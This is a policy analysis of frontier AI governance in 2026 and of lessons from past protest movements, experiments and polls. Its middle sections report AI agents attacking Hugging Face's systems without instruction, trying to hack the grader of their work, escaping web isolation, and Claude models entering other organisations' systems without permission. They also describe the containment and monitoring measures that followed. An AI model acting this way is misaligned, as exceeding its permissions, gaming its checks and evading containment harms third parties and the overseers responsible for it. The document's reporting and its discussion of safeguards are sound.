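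Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic commits to the industry-wide measures only where it is confident that other relevant developers are following them. This resembles the conditional promise that Stop the AI Race began marching for a month later, although Anthropic's commitment mainly concerns safeguards. In place of the promise it dropped, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

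The change matters for judging what followed, because Anthropic kept its unconditional promise for less than two and a half years and dropped it before having to act on it.

### June: the government intervenes

In early June President Trump issued an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed it. Anthropic was already limiting access to its Mythos model to a small group of trusted partners.

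On 12 June the Commerce Department went much further, using export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argued that the government now had a licensing system in practice.

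None of the campaigns had forced a frontier firm to withdraw a model. There is no sign that officials were responding to campaigners, and withdrawing a model does not stop a company from training the next one. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework, so outsiders have little evidence for judging its reasons.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He was then more worried about slow politics than about fast AI, but by September he also wanted AI to slow down.

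### July to October: the Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's pauses

In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Nobody had asked them to, and the attack was unrelated to their task. According to Amodei, they also tried to hack into the system that graded their work, and some sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. OpenAI later disclosed that the model had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*).

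Other firms had similar problems. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta disclosed an incident of its own, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

Axios reported that on 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. On 20 September OpenAI also halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that an internal model had got round security safeguards and reached the internet.

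The second pause ended on 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

For 11 days OpenAI, one of the leading firms, did roughly what campaigners had been asking for since 2023. But the pause covered only one company, and no law or agreement governed how long it lasted. Sales also continued. On 29 September, while training was still halted, OpenAI launched a range of products designed to make AI more independent, as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

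### 12 September: Amodei's three steps

Amodei's first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down: AI was speeding up the research that produced its successors, and the Hugging Face incident showed what badly aligned agents could do. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He told CBS News that the pace of AI's growth was itself a "warning sign" (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*). These are one executive's forecasts, though he was arguing against his company's immediate interest in selling better models sooner.

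Amodei's plan had three steps.

- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier firm would admit them. They would check that it was keeping its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Firms in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on how fast AI could advance unchecked. They would need government help, because some forms of coordination raise legal problems.
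- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments as far as they could verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. In the two-firm example, embedded evaluators would make cheating more likely to be caught. The White House has since made a small start on the third step by moving towards an incident-reporting hotline with China.

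Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably, according to Karpf. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella agreed within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented and Washington called the idea a hoax. Agreeing committed them to little at that stage. Musk had also signed the 2023 pause letter, then publicly launched xAI that July.

### 29 September: the White House Accord

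Less than three weeks after the essay, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's new name for AI. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI, and Huang. Mascellino describes four layers of control that the companies agreed to set up:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, and keep them from hacking other systems
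- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the work and makes sure the company fixes problems.

The accord created no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. The signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to write the measures into law. Deutscher points out that several of the measures were already standard practice at these companies.

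A firm could comply with all four layers and still train its next model as fast as it liked. The accord therefore partly meets campaigners' mildest demand, which is for outside scrutiny, but does nothing to slow development. It is still a shift for the administration, which had dismissed Amodei's warnings two weeks earlier. Amodei told reporters it was "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility", Basu reported.

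### 30 November: five principles and a six-week delay

Amodei's second essay outlined a law on frontier AI and listed measures Anthropic had begun to take without one. The table separates the proposed law from those measures. It draws on Stanton (2026), *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*; Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*; Parekh; and Anthropic's own policy.

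| Principle | What Amodei wants the law to require | What Anthropic has done |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a firm starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Committed in February to regular risk reports |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed organisations, with a government power to block releases and internal training | Paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve |
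| Embedded evaluators | Roughly employee-like access at every frontier firm | Gave such access to METR, SecureBio and Accenture |
| Speed limit on recursive self-improvement | A waiting period before a much more capable model can help to improve later ones | Adopted a 14-day wait |
| Pacing | A block on models whose safety and security have not kept up with their capabilities | Delayed pretraining of its next model from November until at least January |

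Amodei also considered a limit on the computing power that firms may use for AI research. He prefers blocking unsafe models, because a firm could then go faster by making its models safer. He suggested that a federal AI standards centre could decide when to require a pause. Lotz quotes him as wanting a federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so states could go further in most areas. That position puts Anthropic at odds with the broad preemption in the Senate's September draft.

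According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Reassigning people who know how to make models more capable may slow a firm more than a short delay does. But Parekh notes that Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

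The waiting period is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggested the law should require of everyone (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). If a new model makes research twice as fast as its predecessor did, waiting 14 days to use it sets the company back seven days, since research continues with the old model in the meantime. A 60 to 90 day wait would set it back 30 to 45 days. Both delays would be shorter if the new model were a smaller improvement.

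Amodei still thinks stopping or pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable, and says Anthropic believes AI can be built safely and would stop if it "ever came to believe differently". This is an unconditional promise like the one the company dropped in February, but it has no stated threshold and only Anthropic can judge when it applies.

Later the same day, Altman and Brockman published an essay proposing shared safety standards and a limit, which would change over time, on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Lotz reports no new delay at OpenAI alongside these proposals.

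### Why the firms and the government moved

The Hugging Face incident seems the most likely cause of the change in the firms' behaviour. Amodei named it as a reason, OpenAI's first pause came the month after it, and the accord deals directly with models that hack other systems. The second escape was a more immediate cause of OpenAI's September pause. Earlier warnings from inside OpenAI had achieved much less. Basu cites a New York Times report that the company's executives dismissed safety concerns months before its models began hacking outsiders.

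An escape alone is mainly a reason to improve containment, which a company can do without slowing anything else. Amodei's other stated reason, AI-driven research, better explains why he also wanted slower progress. METR's November assessment of Anthropic later supported his factual claims.

Employees' influence is difficult to separate from that of their managers, so it is unclear whether staff changed a chief executive's mind. Amodei's plan took its name from the July petition, but he had signed that petition himself, and Jacob Coxon's resignation may have affected only the timing of the essay.

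Protesters have a slightly stronger claim to have influenced November's concessions than September's. More than 100 people gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, and less than two weeks later Amodei announced a limit on it. Nolan presents the proposed 14-day waiting period as an answer to such concerns. But the wait falls far short of a ban, and Amodei had been calling recursive self-improvement a danger since September. Press accounts of the essay don't report him crediting the protesters.

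Pending bills probably affected the form of the concessions more than their substance. The accord came six days after Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced their bill to ban superintelligence, and opponents of such bills can offer a voluntary scheme as an alternative. The second essay appeared four weeks after Democrats won control of Congress. Their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had already promised to make AI regulation a priority, and a company that expects a law has good reason to draft one itself. But no bill had required Anthropic to delay its own model.

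Commercial interest explains the call for an industry-wide slowdown better than it explains the delay, because a leading firm that slows down alone gives its rivals time to catch up. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial". Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares, which had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before, rose about 8% to $98.85 on the morning of the announcement. The rise may have had other causes, but a reputation for safety can be worth money to a newly listed company that sells AI to cautious businesses.

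Altman also had commercial reasons to consider. In September he said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu notes that the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, so the delay did not mean giving up the money it needed to grow.

The June order and the export controls came before the Hugging Face incident, so the government's own security concerns must explain some of what it did. Nobody outside the White House can say how much security fears, the companies' recent failures and a wish to avoid legislation shortly before an election each contributed to the September accord. All three were reasons for a public agreement with no penalties.

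### The critics

Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks embedded evaluators will fail without legal force. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors only because the government threatens them with large fines if they don't. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so an assessor on a fifth of an employee's pay would soon apply to join the company. He expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron. Karpf cites another critic, SE Gyges, who argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

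Amodei partly answered this objection in his second essay. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation" by large technology companies as a complete solution, and asked Congress to require access for evaluators. Until Congress does, Karpf's warning that Anthropic will revise its proposals when they get in its way is hard to dismiss, because the company has already revised its promise to pause.

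Critics who want frontier development stopped say Amodei is asking for too little. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports much of the proposed law, including its protection of state powers and existing liability rules. But in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can lead a "race to the top" on safety, and that this encourages its rivals to race toward both. If even the best firm's safety standards are "woefully inadequate", as he believes, the safer practices aren't worth the faster race. Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the field, but claims that a leader can do more to raise other companies' standards. His examples show rivals copying particular practices, but not that the gain in safety outweighs the extra speed.

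Karpf makes the opposite complaint, that the plan suits Anthropic too well. The plan would require competitors to adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. The draft law would apply only to firms at or near the frontier, which protects small companies from its costs but could burden one that was just catching up. A useful safety rule may well suit a firm that already follows it, but Anthropic should not be the one to write the details of rules that favor it.

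Other opponents worry about China. Amodei puts the American lead at no more than six to 12 months in most cases, so a six-week delay across the American industry could use up almost a quarter of a six-month lead. He would compensate by restricting China's access to chips, chipmaking equipment and foreign data centres, and by guarding American models against theft and copying. The plan therefore depends on export controls working, and it would do little to persuade Beijing to join the global agreement in his third step. Huang, who dissented in September, has a financial interest in fewer controls because Nvidia sells the chips.

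### Whether development has slowed

AI models' capabilities show no sign of a slowdown yet. The best recent evidence, METR's November finding about Anthropic, points to faster progress, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in the autumn despite its two pauses. But METR's finding came too early to test the effect of the 30 November measures.

Those measures could have a modest effect. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, delaying the whole trend by six weeks would make that length about a fifth shorter at any later date than without the delay. Anthropic's delay is likely to matter less, because its researchers can improve their methods while they wait and its rivals have not promised to wait. The model concerned will not begin pretraining until January at the earliest.

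## What past movements and experiments show about protest

No campaign has measurably slowed frontier AI, so organisers look to movements that restrained other technologies and practices. They cite the nuclear freeze of the 1980s, the European protests against genetically modified (GM) crops, and the campaigns that got food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Researchers have also run experiments on protest and on warnings about AI.

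### The nuclear freeze

In April 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher studying at MIT, published a four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race". She proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union simultaneously stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. American peace groups had been asking their own country to stop alone. In the two-firm example, a side that stops alone while its rival races does worst. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Forsberg told the groups that most Americans would support a halt by both sides.

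Activists took the nuclear freeze to voters before they took it to Congress. In November 1980, Randy Kehler and others put a freeze on the ballot in western Massachusetts, where it won in 59 of the 62 towns that voted. According to Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*, it passed in 30 of the 33 communities that chose Ronald Reagan for president the same day. In June 1982, between 750,000 and a million people rallied for a freeze in New York. That autumn, about a third of the national electorate could vote on one, and it won in nine of ten states. The referendums only asked officials to urge the president to negotiate, and he could ignore them.

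Congress did less. The table lists the main votes, most of them from Voteview, a database of roll calls. The source for the vote on the MX, a new ten-warhead missile, is *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (Cockburn and Ridgeway, 1983).

| Date | Chamber | What it did | Vote | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 1982 | House | Replaced a freeze resolution with one calling for equal reductions | 204–202 | Voteview |
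| December 1982 | Both | Held up money for the MX | | Cockburn and Ridgeway |
| 4 May 1983 | House | Passed an amended freeze resolution | 278–149 | Voteview |
| 31 October 1983 | Senate | Set aside a freeze amendment by Edward Kennedy | 58–40 | Voteview |

The nuclear freeze resolution that passed in 1983 was non-binding. Reagan's supporters had added a clause that would end any freeze if arms reductions did not follow within a set time, as NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* reported. Reagan rejected the resolution anyway. Five polls that year found average support for a freeze of 72%, and the Democrats included a freeze in their 1984 platform, but Reagan won re-election easily.

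Historians still disagree about how far the nuclear freeze movement changed Reagan's policy, but there is stronger evidence that it changed what he said. In April 1982, weeks after two senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began repeating that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Maar found White House memos showing that officials were watching the campaign closely. One aide argued that the administration could not co-opt any significant part of the movement unless it adopted "freeze language". Officials softened their words because of the movement, but partly to defeat it. Maar thinks that Reagan's plan for a missile shield, announced in 1983, then took away the campaign's momentum.

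The dispute over the treaties is harder to settle. Freeman, in *Dreams for a Decade*, credits activists with moving both governments from limiting nuclear arms to reducing them. In a review of her book, Griffith (2025) calls this an exaggeration. Reagan wanted to eliminate intermediate-range missiles, not freeze them, and he first stationed hundreds of new ones in Western Europe as bargaining chips, which a freeze would have forbidden. The 1987 treaty that removed these missiles matched his plan better than Forsberg's.

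Others credit the arms build-up. George Bush claimed in 1992, "We said 'peace through strength,' and it worked." Wittner replies in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that former Soviet leaders denied being intimidated by American weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev said in 1988 that his new thinking had absorbed the demands of antiwar organisations. Such a statement from a decision-maker is good evidence of a movement's influence, although Gorbachev was also seeking goodwill in the West.

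In *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Harrison (2023) estimated that protest raised the chance of Reagan's move towards a freeze by 20 to 40 percentage points, and the chance of the later treaties by 5 to 15 points. These figures are informed guesses. Harrison spent only a few hours on each case, and he has taken part in AI protests.

The disarmament movement's clearest material gain was a cut to the MX missile programme. Five years of lobbying helped reduce the planned number of missiles from 200 to 50, according to Cortright (2022), in *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now*. Cortright ran one of the disarmament groups at the time, so he has an interest in crediting the lobbying, but Congress certainly did cut the programme.

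Lovely (2026), in *Freeze AI!*, recommends the movement as a model for AI campaigners, and Irreplaceable borrowed its language for the October walkout. The movement's demand for a halt by both sides transfers well to AI. Campaigners can use it to answer the charge that they would be surrendering to a rival, and voters can understand it without knowing how the technology works.

The Pentagon needs money from Congress to buy missiles, so opponents of the MX could press Congress to withhold it. That tactic doesn't transfer to AI firms, which raise their money from investors and customers. Voters could also oppose a missile without giving up anything in daily life, whereas more than a billion people use ChatGPT every week. Everyone knew what a nuclear weapon had done to Hiroshima, and AI has no comparable example. Training runs are also easier to hide than missiles.

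Time is another problem. Seven years and eight months passed between Forsberg's call and the 1987 treaty. If an AI campaign took as long from the March 2023 pause letter, it would get its first treaty in November 2030.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

European protesters against GM crops got a moratorium. Most Europeans had ignored the technology through the 1980s and early 1990s. GM crops began arriving in Europe in 1996, during a scare over mad cow disease, and early in 1997 scientists announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep. Newspapers became more hostile to GM food, although neither event had any bearing on its safety. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain.

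In 1997 several governments banned genetically modified (GM) crops that the European Union had already approved. Friends of the Earth and other groups pressured supermarkets, and the British chain Iceland dropped GM ingredients in March 1998. Other large retailers followed by the spring of 1999. That June five governments, enough to block a decision, refused to approve any more GM crops. The EU approved none for several years, though it never passed a formal ban.

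The retailers acted after the first national bans, so they strengthened a change that had already begun. Their withdrawal showed politicians that food companies expected shoppers to care. Harrison, who studied this case in much more depth than the others, estimates that protest raised the chance of the moratorium by 30 to 50 percentage points.

European governments could stop new crops by withholding the approval that seed companies needed before they could sell them. A frontier AI firm needs no formal approval to train a model, so politicians who want to stop it must first pass a law. The MONITOR Act would move the United States closer to the European system, but only for model releases.

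Like AI campaigners, and unlike the nuclear freeze movement, protesters against GM crops had neither a disaster to point to nor massive crowds, but they still won. AI campaigners arguably have a better example to cite, since the attack on Hugging Face involved the technology they are warning about.

But the seed companies had much less at stake than AI companies do. Worldwide sales of GM seed were about $2.3 billion in 1999, a third of 1% of what the largest technology companies were expected to invest in data centres in 2026. Shoppers noticed little benefit from GM food and could easily do without it.

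The moratorium also did not stop the technology from being used elsewhere. By 2018 farmers in Europe were growing about 0.1 million hectares of GM crops, while American farmers were growing more than 70 million. Campaigners who wanted to keep GM food out of European fields and shops could accept that. But a regional moratorium on AI would not help people who fear extinction, because a dangerous model trained abroad could kill them as easily as one trained at home.

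### Cage-free eggs

Animal welfare groups have won more promises from companies than any campaign against AI has. They usually picked a single food company, retailer or hotel chain and asked for a specific change, such as buying only cage-free eggs by a certain date. Some groups negotiated with the company, while others organised petitions and protests if it refused. Full-time staff kept up the pressure for months.

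The history of American anti-abortion campaigns suggests that boycotting everything one company sells may work better than boycotting one type of product from every company. On that evidence, QuitGPT chose well in targeting a single company, and Gary Marcus's call to boycott every company's generative AI was less promising.

Animal welfare campaigns changed what companies bought as well as what they promised. A major funder of the campaigns counted about 3,000 new corporate policies over ten years. It also reported that nearly 1,000 companies had gone cage-free, or 88% of those whose deadline had passed. The funder has an interest in reporting success, and the percentage leaves out companies with later deadlines.

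A former campaigner at The Humane League, one of these groups, thinks most companies give in if they expect holding out to cost more than the change. Suppose a hotel chain spends $10 million a year on eggs and would pay 15% more for cage-free ones. Giving in would cost $1.5 million a year, so a campaign that threatens $2 million in lost bookings and wasted staff time should succeed. The company also knows in advance roughly how much the switch will cost.

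A pause could cost a frontier firm far more than buying better eggs costs a hotel, though nobody can say how much. If a year's pause cost OpenAI a tenth of its annualised revenue, it would lose $5 billion. The cancellations claimed by QuitGPT were worth at most about 1% of that. A firm that pauses also has to worry about losing its market to a Chinese competitor, which a hotel buying better eggs does not.

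This difference may explain why the egg pledges lasted. A company can keep such a pledge whatever its competitors do, whereas Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because its competitors were moving ahead. Egg campaigners could also show shoppers a photograph of a hen in a cage and name an existing standard for the company to meet. Campaigners who ask an AI firm for an outside audit may first have to settle what the auditor should test. The egg campaigners' approach suits limited demands like an audit much better than a pause.

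### Experiments on disruptive tactics

Activists who break the law for a cause tend to become less popular. In one experiment, participants read an article about Free the Vulnerable, a fictional animal rights group. Its members marched peacefully in one version, while in two others they committed crimes such as breaking into an animal testing facility.

| Protest in the article | Support for the movement | Identification with the movement |
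|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3.07 | 2.70 |
| Extreme | 2.60 | 2.48 |
| Highly extreme | 2.62 | 2.28 |

Support fell by about 15% between the peaceful march and the extreme protest, but the most extreme tactics did not reduce it further. The same researchers found similar drops in support with articles about Black Lives Matter and about protests against Donald Trump, even among people likely to sympathise. They also found that activists were willing to use extreme tactics because they expected those tactics to win public support.

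Defenders of disruption point out that an unpopular group can still help its cause. People who dislike a blockade may still agree with its aim or turn to a milder group. The sociologists Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the second possibility, called the radical flank effect, in two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate. Participants supported a moderate group more if they had also read about a radical one, even though the moderate group was described the same way. The effect depended on the radicals' tactics, such as destroying property, and not on how much they demanded.

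These results are compatible, because the radicals lose support while the moderates gain some by looking more reasonable in comparison. But the participants answered soon after reading a short text, so the effect may be weaker in ordinary life.

In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, London's orbital motorway, for several days. In surveys of about 1,400 people before and after the protest, support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental group, rose from roughly 50% to 53%. The surveys had no control group, and a United Nations climate summit was taking place the same week, so the protest may not have caused the rise.

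Stop AI's tactics are unlikely to have helped or hurt PauseAI much so far. Almost everyone in Britain had heard of Just Stop Oil, but few people have heard of Stop AI, whose blockades got little coverage. People can't compare moderate groups with a radical one they don't know about, and most people probably couldn't name a moderate AI group to support instead.

### Which warnings persuade people

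In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, a frightening message about extinction raised their sense of the danger the most and had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause. A more hopeful message did more to raise support for regulation, apparently because it persuaded people that regulation could work. Groups that want a pause may therefore need different advertisements from groups that want audits.

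Frightening people may not get them to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that extinction warnings have failed to mobilise the public for long because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the danger to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people, and the Centre for Future Generations, which helped write the paper, singles out risks to jobs and children in its summary. Jacob Coxon's later resignation showed that an extinction warning can get attention, but the marches that followed were small, so the argument about mobilisation still looks sound.

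Campaigners can also combine present harms and future catastrophe in one message. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious played messages to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one sequence appealed to all the groups. It began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, went on to the Hugging Face attack, and ended with future catastrophe. The finding is useful to speechwriters but is weak evidence that the message persuades people, because the firm did not compare these groups with people who heard no message. The message also argued for guardrails, which many people who oppose a pause would accept.

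Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that headlines about catastrophic AI risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about the harm AI does already. In their three experiments, 10,800 people read headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. Participants were more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe throughout. The results count against critics' long-standing complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms.

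*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that this counts against a simple version of the complaint that debate about extinction distracts from present harms, but notes that it leaves open whether the debate diverts funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Voters can worry about both problems more easily than a small regulator can investigate both. Even so, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found the complaint "largely unsupported", because attention to present harms had held up or even grown alongside the debate about extinction.

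### Support in polls

Polls find large majorities for slowing AI down, but the size of the majority depends on the question.

| Poll | What people were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | "Slow, heavily regulated" development of advanced AI | 73% in favour |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | An "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% in favour |
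| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | No regulation, required safeguards or a ban | Voters preferred required safeguards |

The first two results come from Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*. If the same people answered both questions, at least 37% favoured both slow development and an immediate pause (73 + 64 − 100). They might want a pause first and slow development later. Or they might agree with anything that sounds careful, in which case the 64% figure for a pause overstates how many people would still support one after hearing its downsides.

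AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) used a tougher method for most of its policy questions, asking people to choose between options that were each paired with the strongest objection to them. Voters still wanted the government to require safeguards, with negligible differences between the parties, but they preferred safeguards to a ban. Both organisations want stricter rules for AI, so this preference is more believable coming from one of them than it would be from the industry.

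Some people agree with almost any statement, which can distort a poll. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measured support for slowing AI with three statements, each rated from 1 to 7. The researchers reversed the scores for one of them, "I oppose government regulation that slows down AI development", so someone who gave every statement a 6 would average 4.7 (6, 6 and 2). The three statements they used to measure support for bans all favoured a ban, such as "a global ban on data centers" large enough to train AI that is smarter than humans. The same person would score 6 on that measure and look like a firm supporter of a ban.

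Voters also care about many other things, and AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in the Blue Rose Research survey. People can sincerely hold an opinion for years without voting on it.

### Why opinion is not policy

Much of a change in survey answers never affects legislators. As an invented example, suppose a film about extinction raises support for a pause by ten percentage points among its viewers, and a fifth of voters watch it. Support rises by two points overall. If half of that wears off before the election, one point is left. If one in 20 of the remaining converts lets the issue decide their vote, the film changes one vote in 2,000. That could decide a very close race, but few politicians would notice it. A campaign can improve any of these numbers, but an experiment that surveys people straight after they see a message measures only the initial rise in support among those people.

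Politicians can also satisfy a majority of voters with something much weaker than campaigners want. A voter who asks for required safeguards may be content with a disclosure law like California's. In 1983, members of the House could tell voters they supported a nuclear freeze after passing a resolution that did not halt any weapons programs. The Senate rejected even a non-binding freeze by 18 votes, although about 72% of Americans supported a freeze.

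Forsberg and a colleague, George Sommaripa, planned for the freeze campaign to win over peace groups first, then major interest groups and the wider public, and only then to bring the issue into elections. But members of Congress introduced their own freeze resolutions before the campaign was ready, and it lost control of the wording. AI campaigners could face the same problem, since several members of Congress have already written bills while the movement outside Congress is still small.

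Many people who support slowing AI doubt that a slowdown will happen. About half of those in the Future of Life Institute's survey expected companies to develop advanced AI quickly and with minimal safeguards. People who think the outcome is settled have little reason to march, write to a senator or change their vote, even if they tell pollsters they support a slowdown.
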